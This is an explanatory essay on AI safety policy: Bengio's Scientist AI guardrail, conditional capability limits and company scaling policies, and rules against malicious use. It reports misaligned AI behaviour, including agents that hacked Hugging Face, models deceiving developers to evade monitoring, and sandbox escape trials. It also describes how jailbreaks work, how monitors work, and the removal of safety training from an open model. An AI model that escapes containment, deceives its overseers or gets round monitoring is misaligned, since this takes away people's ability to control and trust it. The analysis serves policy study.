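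In *The Scientist AI*, Bengio's colleagues Fornasiere, Richardson et al. (2026) describe agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and argue that removing any one of them greatly reduces the danger. They want to increase intelligence while restricting the other two. Bengio thinks current training makes this difficult because it gives models goals that nobody specified. Pre-training teaches them to imitate people, who have goals such as survival, and post-training rewards answers that people like.

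Scientist AI would change both the data and the training. Its developers would label most text as a record that somebody made a claim, with details such as the author and date. Only direct measurements, proven results and program outputs would count as observed facts. If people flooded the internet with statements that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to repeat them, while Scientist AI would learn that people say this without necessarily rating the claim as more likely to be true.

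The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. During training it has to explain why people made the claims in its data, and the possible explanations must always include that a claim is correct. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a set of starting assumptions on all the evidence. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible explanations, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

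The most important rule is that training must not reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer on Brazil's team who has to forecast the World Cup. He could make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of past data, so training could not reward it for making its own predictions come true. It could still forecast the effects of an answer when asked.

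A guardrail would use these forecasts to estimate, before releasing an answer, how much the release would raise the chance of harm compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds the figure. The Predictor could check other systems' actions in the same way, such as an agent's proposal to install a software patch (*AI Safety*, 2026).

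### How strong the safety argument is

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would probably cause serious harm even behind its guardrail. In simplified notation:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If every Predictor that random initial settings could produce were grouped by how well it meets the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

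These numbers are only an illustration, and the case that C and R are both small still rests on argument. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to make many mutually consistent errors about safety. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards the harm. This seems plausible for a conspiracy that needs hundreds of false answers, but it is less reassuring for a disaster that a single wrong answer could cause. Their argument also leaves out harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

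The design is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues specify what data labelling must achieve but don't give a complete method. They would label a source as a claim when in doubt, which should keep most propaganda from entering as fact. But this leaves the Predictor with few confirmed facts in subjects such as history and politics, and they acknowledge that its ability to judge truth there needs testing.

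In July 2026 LawZero had about 40 employees and hadn't decided what its eventual product would be, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. It plans to expand its research team, obtain computing capacity in Canada and open an office in Berlin.

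Wiblin reports that critics fear the project will still come too late, because frontier capabilities are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio would also like more time. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. So he doesn't treat limiting autonomy as a complete substitute for limiting capability.

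### Turning a predictor into an agent

A few lines of code may be enough to turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. A programmer could list possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, carry out the best one, and repeat. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that developers can easily give an ordinary language model goals in a similar way.

Bengio accepts this and now plans to build an agent himself. In a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he wants to build it after the guardrail, from the same honest Predictor and with the same kind of safety guarantees. Its goals would be in program code that people can read and check, instead of somewhere inside the network.

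This would improve transparency, but it brings back a problem the pure Predictor avoided. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If an agent searches through 100,000 harmful plans that would achieve its goal, about ten should pass. Bengio recognises the problem and compares it to jailbreaking. Part of his response is to have the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject any plan it can't judge confidently. Whether this works depends on how well the Predictor detects its own errors, especially on unusual plans that an intelligent agent has selected from a huge number. The published proof doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor.

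### What buyers want

Companies are investing in agents because customers want work done, and an assistant that can't act leaves much of it to them. Having a person approve every step can use up most of the time saved. If an agent takes 1,000 small actions on a project and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking takes more than eight hours.

Limits on autonomy are more practical if they apply mainly to actions that are damaging or hard to undo. For instance, the booking agent could add appointments freely but need approval to cancel a whole day's. Liability might also make buyers more cautious. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover AI-related losses, which suggests that some buyers would pay for a system they could insure. Bengio also claims that agents built on his Predictor might reason better than ordinary ones, but confirming this would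 require a working system. Without one, competition will continue to favour developers who grant more autonomy.

### Whether general skill stays confined

*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the deeper objection that skills learned for one task carry over to others. An AI trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue cars. Similarly, a system that could persuade almost any politician just by talking would need to understand people in detail and plan around their reactions. Those skills would also help it escape its operators' control, so restricting it to conversation would not make it weak.

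The objection is convincing against the idea that a harmless-sounding task requires only harmless abilities. It applies to Scientist AI only if the system has goals that escaping would help it achieve. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor would have general and potentially dangerous knowledge, but argue that it would have no reason to use that knowledge. The main disagreement is therefore whether training can produce great intelligence without producing goals, and nobody has tested this with a Predictor as capable as the most advanced AI systems.

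Narrow systems avoid the problem, but the same website says they would change too little. It points out that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, didn't transform the economy, whereas ChatGPT led people to expect that AI would. AlphaFold is a good counterexample if the aim is to get valuable science from safe tools, but it doesn't meet the website's standard, which is an AI use that would stop someone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. To prevent that, limits on autonomy would have to apply to every developer, as would a capability cap.

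### When the user supplies the goal

A system without goals can still help a person who has bad ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that human misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy. A poisoner, for example, only needs a model that can correctly identify which of several recipes will work.

Fornasiere and colleagues agree that access to Scientist AI would need restrictions. They are optimistic that two restrictions could be enough for a public version. The first would allow only questions about facts, not about how a person or other agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. The second would use another copy of the system to block questions likely to lead to serious harm. LawZero also expects familiar jailbreaks to be less effective, because the Predictor would treat an order to ignore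 its instructions as a record that somebody wrote those words.

This defence is promising against a single obvious request. It would be weaker against someone who splits a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent, and it would fail if they had a copy of the weights and removed the guardrail. Limiting autonomy does make attacks take more work. A criminal with a text-only model has to send the fraudulent emails or break into the computers himself, while a capable agent could do both for thousands of targets at once. The limit therefore helps most against attacks that require a lot of routine work, and least when the attacker lacks only a piece of knowledge.

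## The case for raising capability only as fast as safety can be shown

A conditional limit lets developers build more capable systems only after they show that their safeguards are good enough for the next step. There is no fixed ceiling, so capability can keep rising as long as safety research goes well, but development has to wait if the research stalls. The idea appeals to people who take the dangers seriously but think a halt would be impossible or would mean giving up too much. The heads of several leading AI companies now support versions of it, which makes some critics suspicious.

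### How a conditional limit works

A developer starts by describing a dangerous ability precisely enough to test for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The developer then tests new models for that ability and, if a model has it, may continue only with the safeguards the threshold requires.

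A developer might have to show safety before releasing a model or before continuing to develop it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the lower threshold, High, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the higher threshold, Critical, also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. These earlier safeguards make sense for a system that can break into well-protected computers, because it could do damage from inside the laboratory.

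The difficulty is deciding what counts as sufficient evidence of safety. An engineer can load a lift beyond its rated weight and see whether the cable holds. Developers can similarly test their safeguards against misuse by paying people to attack them and counting how often the attacks succeed. Misalignment is harder to test for because a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently when it has a real opportunity to cause harm.

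### What the companies promise now

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The early versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that those versions also committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and promised to delay development only when it believes both that it is leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

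One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the new condition also lets Anthropic go ahead with safeguards it considers inadequate if a rival is level with it. July's version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own duties, which include a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. These duties help others see when safeguards are lagging, but they don't oblige the company to stop.

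OpenAI's thresholds were seriously tested in the summer of 2026. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, and with early evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards high-scoring outputs) on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

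OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the company's Critical threshold, and released it two days later. The company had to add stronger safeguards before the release, which is how a conditional limit is supposed to work. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself, so the public largely had to trust that the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the meantime it has added some rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

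The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a "safety case review" before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. Reviewers look for a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Models that could greatly speed up AI research also need this review before large-scale use inside the company.

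All three companies can rewrite these promises, and they have most reason to do so when keeping them becomes expensive. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause less than two and a half years after making it. OpenAI's pause shows that a voluntary policy can still slow a company, but the pause came after a serious failure, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend anyway.

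### From transparency to a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent several years arguing for fairly light regulation. He expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know exactly how, and he feared that an early law would create useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures, reasoning that the disclosures would help lawmakers write better rules later.

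In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time had come to regulate AI like aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government that could keep an unsafe model off the market. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He welcomed President Trump's executive order of 2 June as an incremental step towards a larger role for government, but thought it didn't go far enough.

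In its Advanced AI Framework, published the same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law for companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Sanders-Casar bill would impose its pause at the same level of computation, while Anthropic's proposal would require testing and reporting.

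The companies would have to test for four risks:

- help with biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that makes the other three worse

They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months, have an independent evaluator review it, and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. An incident could be the theft of a model's weights, for example, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

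Anthropic was less definite about the power to block. It listed options and said that governments could begin with a lighter approach. In one option, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to seek each remedy in court, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second safeguard, the agency could step in only if the developer had neglected its reports or evaluations, or if one of these had shown a significant risk of catastrophe.

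That restriction would protect companies from a government that wanted to punish them for political reasons. It would also leave the most important judgement to the developer and an evaluator it had hired. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. It also suggests pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on the company they were judging. These measures seem essential if the agency can't act on its own view.

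### Why slow down now and not in 2023

The June framework was mostly about which models companies could release. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about how fast companies develop them. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a blog post on the debate that followed, thezvi quotes the AI safety advocate Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until someone can turn it off.

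In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) took up the phrase and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. The incident caused little damage, but he thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

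He didn't support the slowdown that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, because he didn't see how researchers would have used the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the problems that researchers need to understand, so he thinks an extra year or two with them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

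This is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about government. A six-month pause in 2023 would probably have delayed every later model by about six months, leaving researchers no more time between the first models worth studying and the first very dangerous ones. But lawmakers could have used those six months to set up an inspection agency or train its staff, since neither required a deceptive model to examine.

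Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to outside evaluators who could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

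On 29 September the heads of the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord did not rule out regulation but consisted mostly of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Through the accord, more companies endorsed outside checks, but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

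### The five principles

Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details of its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and not only when they released it.
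2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as some banks have supervisors working alongside their staff.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The wait would begin at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it.
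5. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The first two principles go well beyond the June framework, whose power to block applied to deployment. The change fits the events of the summer, when the most worrying behaviour came from models that companies were still testing.

The fifth is the conditional limit itself. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computation and wants an agency to set the thresholds, but he doesn't suggest values for them. Anthropic intends to publish a fuller policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

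The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human participation. Suppose a new model takes T days to build its successor and has to wait W days before it starts. The company can produce at most 365/(T + W) generations a year in this way. If T is a year, a 90-day wait reduces the rate from one generation a year to 0.8. If T is a week, the same wait reduces it from 52 to fewer than four. The rule would therefore slow development at an ordinary pace only modestly, but it would greatly slow the runaway process that Amodei fears.

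Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If T is one week, this wait would still allow about 17 generations a year.

The calculation overstates the rule's effect, though, because a company could keep using its older models during the wait. It could also advance in many small steps, none of which produced a "much more capable" model. Amodei would exempt safety work, but the boundary between safety and capability work may also be hard to enforce. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning helps researchers monitor the model, but it can also help them improve that reasoning.

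Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### OpenAI's moving limit

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue, unusually for this debate, that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Solving alignment would not be enough to remove their limit. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold.

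To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make a model much more capable without coming any closer to the threshold.

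The larger difference from Amodei's plan is that OpenAI would rely on standards that the companies agree on. Its proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei wants the law to settle these matters.

### Is it too weak?

Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence outright, answered Amodei's second essay within hours. "Blog posts are nice," he wrote. "Laws are better." Some AI safety experts also think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If a failure above some capability level would be final, as the second premise of the case for a cap holds, then slower progress would still reach that level.

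Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this unsatisfying. The point about authoritarian states counts against a pause by one country or company, but not against one that includes everybody. Amodei also doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice in time if it couldn't. This omission is more serious, because a conditional limit depends on correctly judging whether its condition has been met.

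thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that its first three principles have enough force. Large companies already test their models, and a company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the letter of the law without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. He also thinks that companies haven't fully kept their promise to give evaluators the access of an employee, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

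A law that could block training would be much stronger than any now in force, so "too weak" describes current practice more fairly than it describes the whole proposal. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that eleven weeks of public appeals by the companies have led to "no new laws, no real enforcement". Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and some Republicans may support them, but the Associated Press expects new laws to be hard to pass, partly because Trump objects to anything that could hinder the industry.

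### Does it protect the companies that propose it?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluations, particularly if they sell only one family of models, but that the many businesses that make small custom models can't.

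He is right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.04% for one with $50 billion. But under the June framework, a start-up making custom models would almost certainly pay nothing, because it would earn and spend far too little for the law to cover it. Amodei's November plan also exempts smaller companies. The objection is stronger for a company that has just crossed the threshold and has to compete with Google.

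The exemption has a drawback, since small models can also be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about them, especially the open-weight ones. A law that goes further to answer Sacks exempts more of these models.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, has nearly the opposite worry. He doesn't think the industry should be trusted to police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public.

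By November, Amodei largely agreed. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that one company that failed to comply could endanger everyone. He also wants the law to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and to let states pass stricter rules. A company that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for this. But Karpf's objection still applies to the companies' present behaviour, because until a law passes they decide when to pause, for how long and on what evidence. It applies even more clearly to OpenAI's plan for companies to agree on standards among themselves.

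### Can anyone show safety yet?

In November OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During research it therefore depends heavily on security and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. It tests the sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

These trials can provide good evidence about today's models, but the next models may be better at escaping. Containing a model in a sandbox is also no evidence that it would behave well outside, where customers will use it. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If a regulator required strong evidence of alignment before the next large increase in capability, the companies probably couldn't provide it today. A strict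 conditional limit might then work much like a cap until alignment research produced that evidence.

If a regulator instead accepted weaker evidence at each step, the chance of at least one mistake would grow with every step. Suppose a company's tests miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the company built ten dangerous models, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If an outside evaluator also missed 10%, and its mistakes were independent of the company's, both would miss the same model only 1% of the time, and the chance of both missing at least one of the ten would be just under 10%. The improvement would be much smaller if the evaluator relied on the company's tests and data, because both would tend to miss the same models.

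In its June framework, Anthropic conceded that a mature system of independent evaluators didn't yet exist, and proposed that developers keep running their own tests alongside outside reviews. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Evaluators may therefore need better access and methods with each generation of models just to remain as reliable as they are now.

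## The case for writing rules with malicious users in mind

Suppose a billion people use a model, and one in a million of them wants to kill on a large scale. A rule written for the typical user would ignore those thousand people. If each had a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A safeguard that stopped nine in ten of them would reduce that chance to just under 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the good intentions of nearly everyone offer little protection if a single person can do enough damage.

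Societies mostly deal with intentional harm by catching and punishing offenders, which leaves other people free to use the same tools. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from a legal research group, explains that responding after the event lets lawmakers learn from what went wrong, but comes too late for harm that happens quickly or can't be undone. Victims also bear the losses first, and compensation may be slow and uncertain. The problem is worse for mass killing, because prison doesn't deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and no individual could compensate thousands of families. The law can punish a failed attempt, but whether an attempt fails depends on luck or good police work.

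LawAI also gives the main reason to hesitate. Lawmakers have to predict harm to prevent it, and they may easily forbid too much when a technology has so many uses.

### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to decide when prevention should start with the AI itself. They divide the path from a bad intention to its consequences into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain:

- **Capabilities.** The person acquires what the misuse requires, which usually includes things other than AI. A toxin designed by a model hurts nobody until someone obtains the ingredients and makes it.
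- **Harm.** The misuse reaches its victims. A social network can still limit the damage from a fake video by labelling it or slowing its spread.
- **Response.** Authorities punish the offender, compensate victims or change the rules. In 2019 a student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho. Partly as a result, the US government's comment website added tests to keep out bots.

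They prefer to act at the later stages where that is enough, because more of the facts are known by then. A social network can see what a video shows and how people are spreading it, while the developer of the model may have seen only an ambiguous request. Restrictions on capabilities are blunter, and nearly all of them also hinder legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they propose estimating it by multiplying two ratios:

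Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught / % of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses)

They describe the second ratio in words as the inverse of their formula, with the loss to legitimate use as the numerator. The formula fits the rest of their argument, in which a higher ratio makes a restriction more attractive.

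A model might have 100 million legitimate uses a year, worth $100 each, and 100 misuses that cause $10 million of harm each. Its Value Ratio is 0.1, so it does ten times as much good as harm. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the misuses and 1% of the legitimate uses. It halves the harm of the misuses it catches and destroys all the value of the legitimate uses it catches. Its Targetedness Ratio is (90% / 1%) × 0.5 = 45, and the product of the two ratios is 4.5. The filter prevents $450 million of harm and loses $100 million in legitimate value. If it caught 20% of legitimate uses instead, the product would be 0.225 and the filter would do more harm than good.

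A precise restriction can be justified even on a model that is very beneficial overall, though a clumsy one cannot. But this conclusion depends on the estimates. If the average misuse caused $1 million of harm instead of $10 million, even the precise filter would not be justified, and for rare disasters nobody knows the figure to within a factor of ten.

The values should also include effects on people who don't use the model. For example, academics who lose access to it can no longer look for its flaws. Preventing misuse can also benefit them. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it, which would make email less useful for everyone.

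### When to restrict capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that favour restricting capabilities:

1. Measures at the later stages don't work well enough. It is difficult to defend against a nuclear weapon, and relying on the threat of retaliation is dangerous, so governments try to stop the weapons from spreading.
2. The harm is large enough. It may outweigh the benefits, as with DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from pictures of people. Or it may be so severe that a carefully targeted restriction is worth its cost, even though the technology does more good than harm.
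3. The restriction has little effect on legitimate use.

It is less clear whether all three conditions have to hold. The paper's abstract joins them with "and", but Anderljung and Hazell write in their blog summary that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" hold. The difference matters when a danger is severe but nobody knows how to target it precisely. Governments would have to leave the capability alone if all three conditions are required, but could restrict it bluntly if only some are and the harm is bad enough. The looser reading seems closer to their view, since they accept fairly blunt measures against severe harm in the same summary, but it also gives regulators much more room to overreach.

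In 2025 Anderljung and Hazell published a journal version with a third author, Moritz von Knebel. Its abstract keeps the three conditions but makes the slightly more cautious claim that they warrant restrictions "in some circumstances". It also adds screening synthetic DNA orders as an example. The case studies are still toxins, harmful images and spear phishing.

### Toxins, images and phishing

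In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug discovery program, and reversed its scoring so that it favoured toxic molecules. Within a few hours, the program had generated more than 40,000 on an ordinary laptop, including some it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. This case fits the conditions well because a chemical attack is hard to defend against, and punishment would ideally come while the attacker is still planning.

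Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only as an online service, with a filter that withholds molecules above a certain toxicity. Researchers working on countermeasures could apply for an exemption, and the owner would keep a log of what the program produced and for whom. But MegaSyn's makers built it from public data and software, so someone with similar skills could build a similar program and avoid these controls. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but still think it is worth reducing the number of people able to cause harm.

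They expect controls on physical materials to matter even more. Companies that make chemicals to order could screen customers' requests. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the American think tank IFP, makes a similar case for synthetic DNA, because a supplier learns from an order both what the customer wants and who the customer is. Such screening works regardless of which AI model an attacker used, and even if the attacker didn't use one.

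Filtering for forbidden words is a poor way to prevent harmful images. A filter may block "breast stroke" and let through "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid". Anderljung and Hazell expected such filters to catch more innocent requests than harmful ones. They preferred that developers put invisible watermarks in the images, which do little by themselves but help social networks recognise the images and label or remove them.

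Spear phishing means sending a fraudulent message tailored to one person, such as the email to the payroll clerk. A model can't easily distinguish it from marketing, so refusing to write anything similar would obstruct a lot of honest business. Detecting the text afterwards was also unreliable when Anderljung and Hazell wrote. An OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. That is a ratio of about three to one, compared with 90 to one for the imaginary filter above. Anderljung and Hazell think the best defence may be software that scans incoming mail for signs of fraud, whether a person or a model wrote it.

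The framework therefore supports a strong restriction on the model in only one of the three cases. This counts in its favour, because a method that always recommended restriction would not help in deciding when to restrict.

### Identity checks, usage limits and tracing

Identity checks connect an account to a real person or organisation. Cloud computing companies probably already check customers against the US government's list of restricted organisations, and they could also screen for others likely to misuse computing power. But proof of identity doesn't show what someone intends, so these checks work best against known offenders and people who fear being identified.

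Usage limits restrict what an account may do, or how much. Developers can apply them more precisely by looking at many requests together, since fifty strange questions may justify an investigation when one would not. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the methods work best if they stay secret, just as speed cameras catch fewer drivers who know where they are. They don't discuss how secrecy would also make it hard for a wrongly suspended user to find out the reason.

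Tracing lets investigators connect an output to the model or account that produced it. A developer can make a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find in a long enough text. Someone can remove the pattern by having another model paraphrase the text. The developer could instead store every output and search the records later, which is harder to evade but worse for privacy. Tracing is well targeted because it has little effect on what honest people can do with a model. It would be least effective against an attacker who doesn't care about getting caught.

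### A three-tier proposal

Tiered access combines these tools and applies them more strictly to stronger systems. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers, run by regulators or independent institutes instead of the developers:

| Tier | Main purpose | Who gets access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, anonymously if they like | Yes |
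| 2 | Research and development | Mostly registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Sometimes |
| 3 | Work that needs frontier AI | Vetted organisations, with every use logged | No |

A system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where it works (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score decides the tier:

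T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

This stops a developer from getting a dangerous model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. But it can be too strict, because it ignores how the properties combine. A small model that ran a greenhouse unattended all summer would be in Tier 3 with the most capable models in the world because of its autonomy alone.

Toh and Jain treat who may use a system and whether anyone should build it as separate questions. They require X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where X is the breadth of access, from 0 (no access) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). The limit B can't rise as capability (C), autonomy (A) or consequences (D) increase, and it can't fall as demonstrated safety (S) improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability, above which nobody should build or run a system. They leave the level of this cap to a separate proposal.

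Supporters of writing rules with malicious users in mind want developers to keep the weights of frontier models private, because a developer loses control of published copies and because safety tests of the original reveal little about altered versions. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200.

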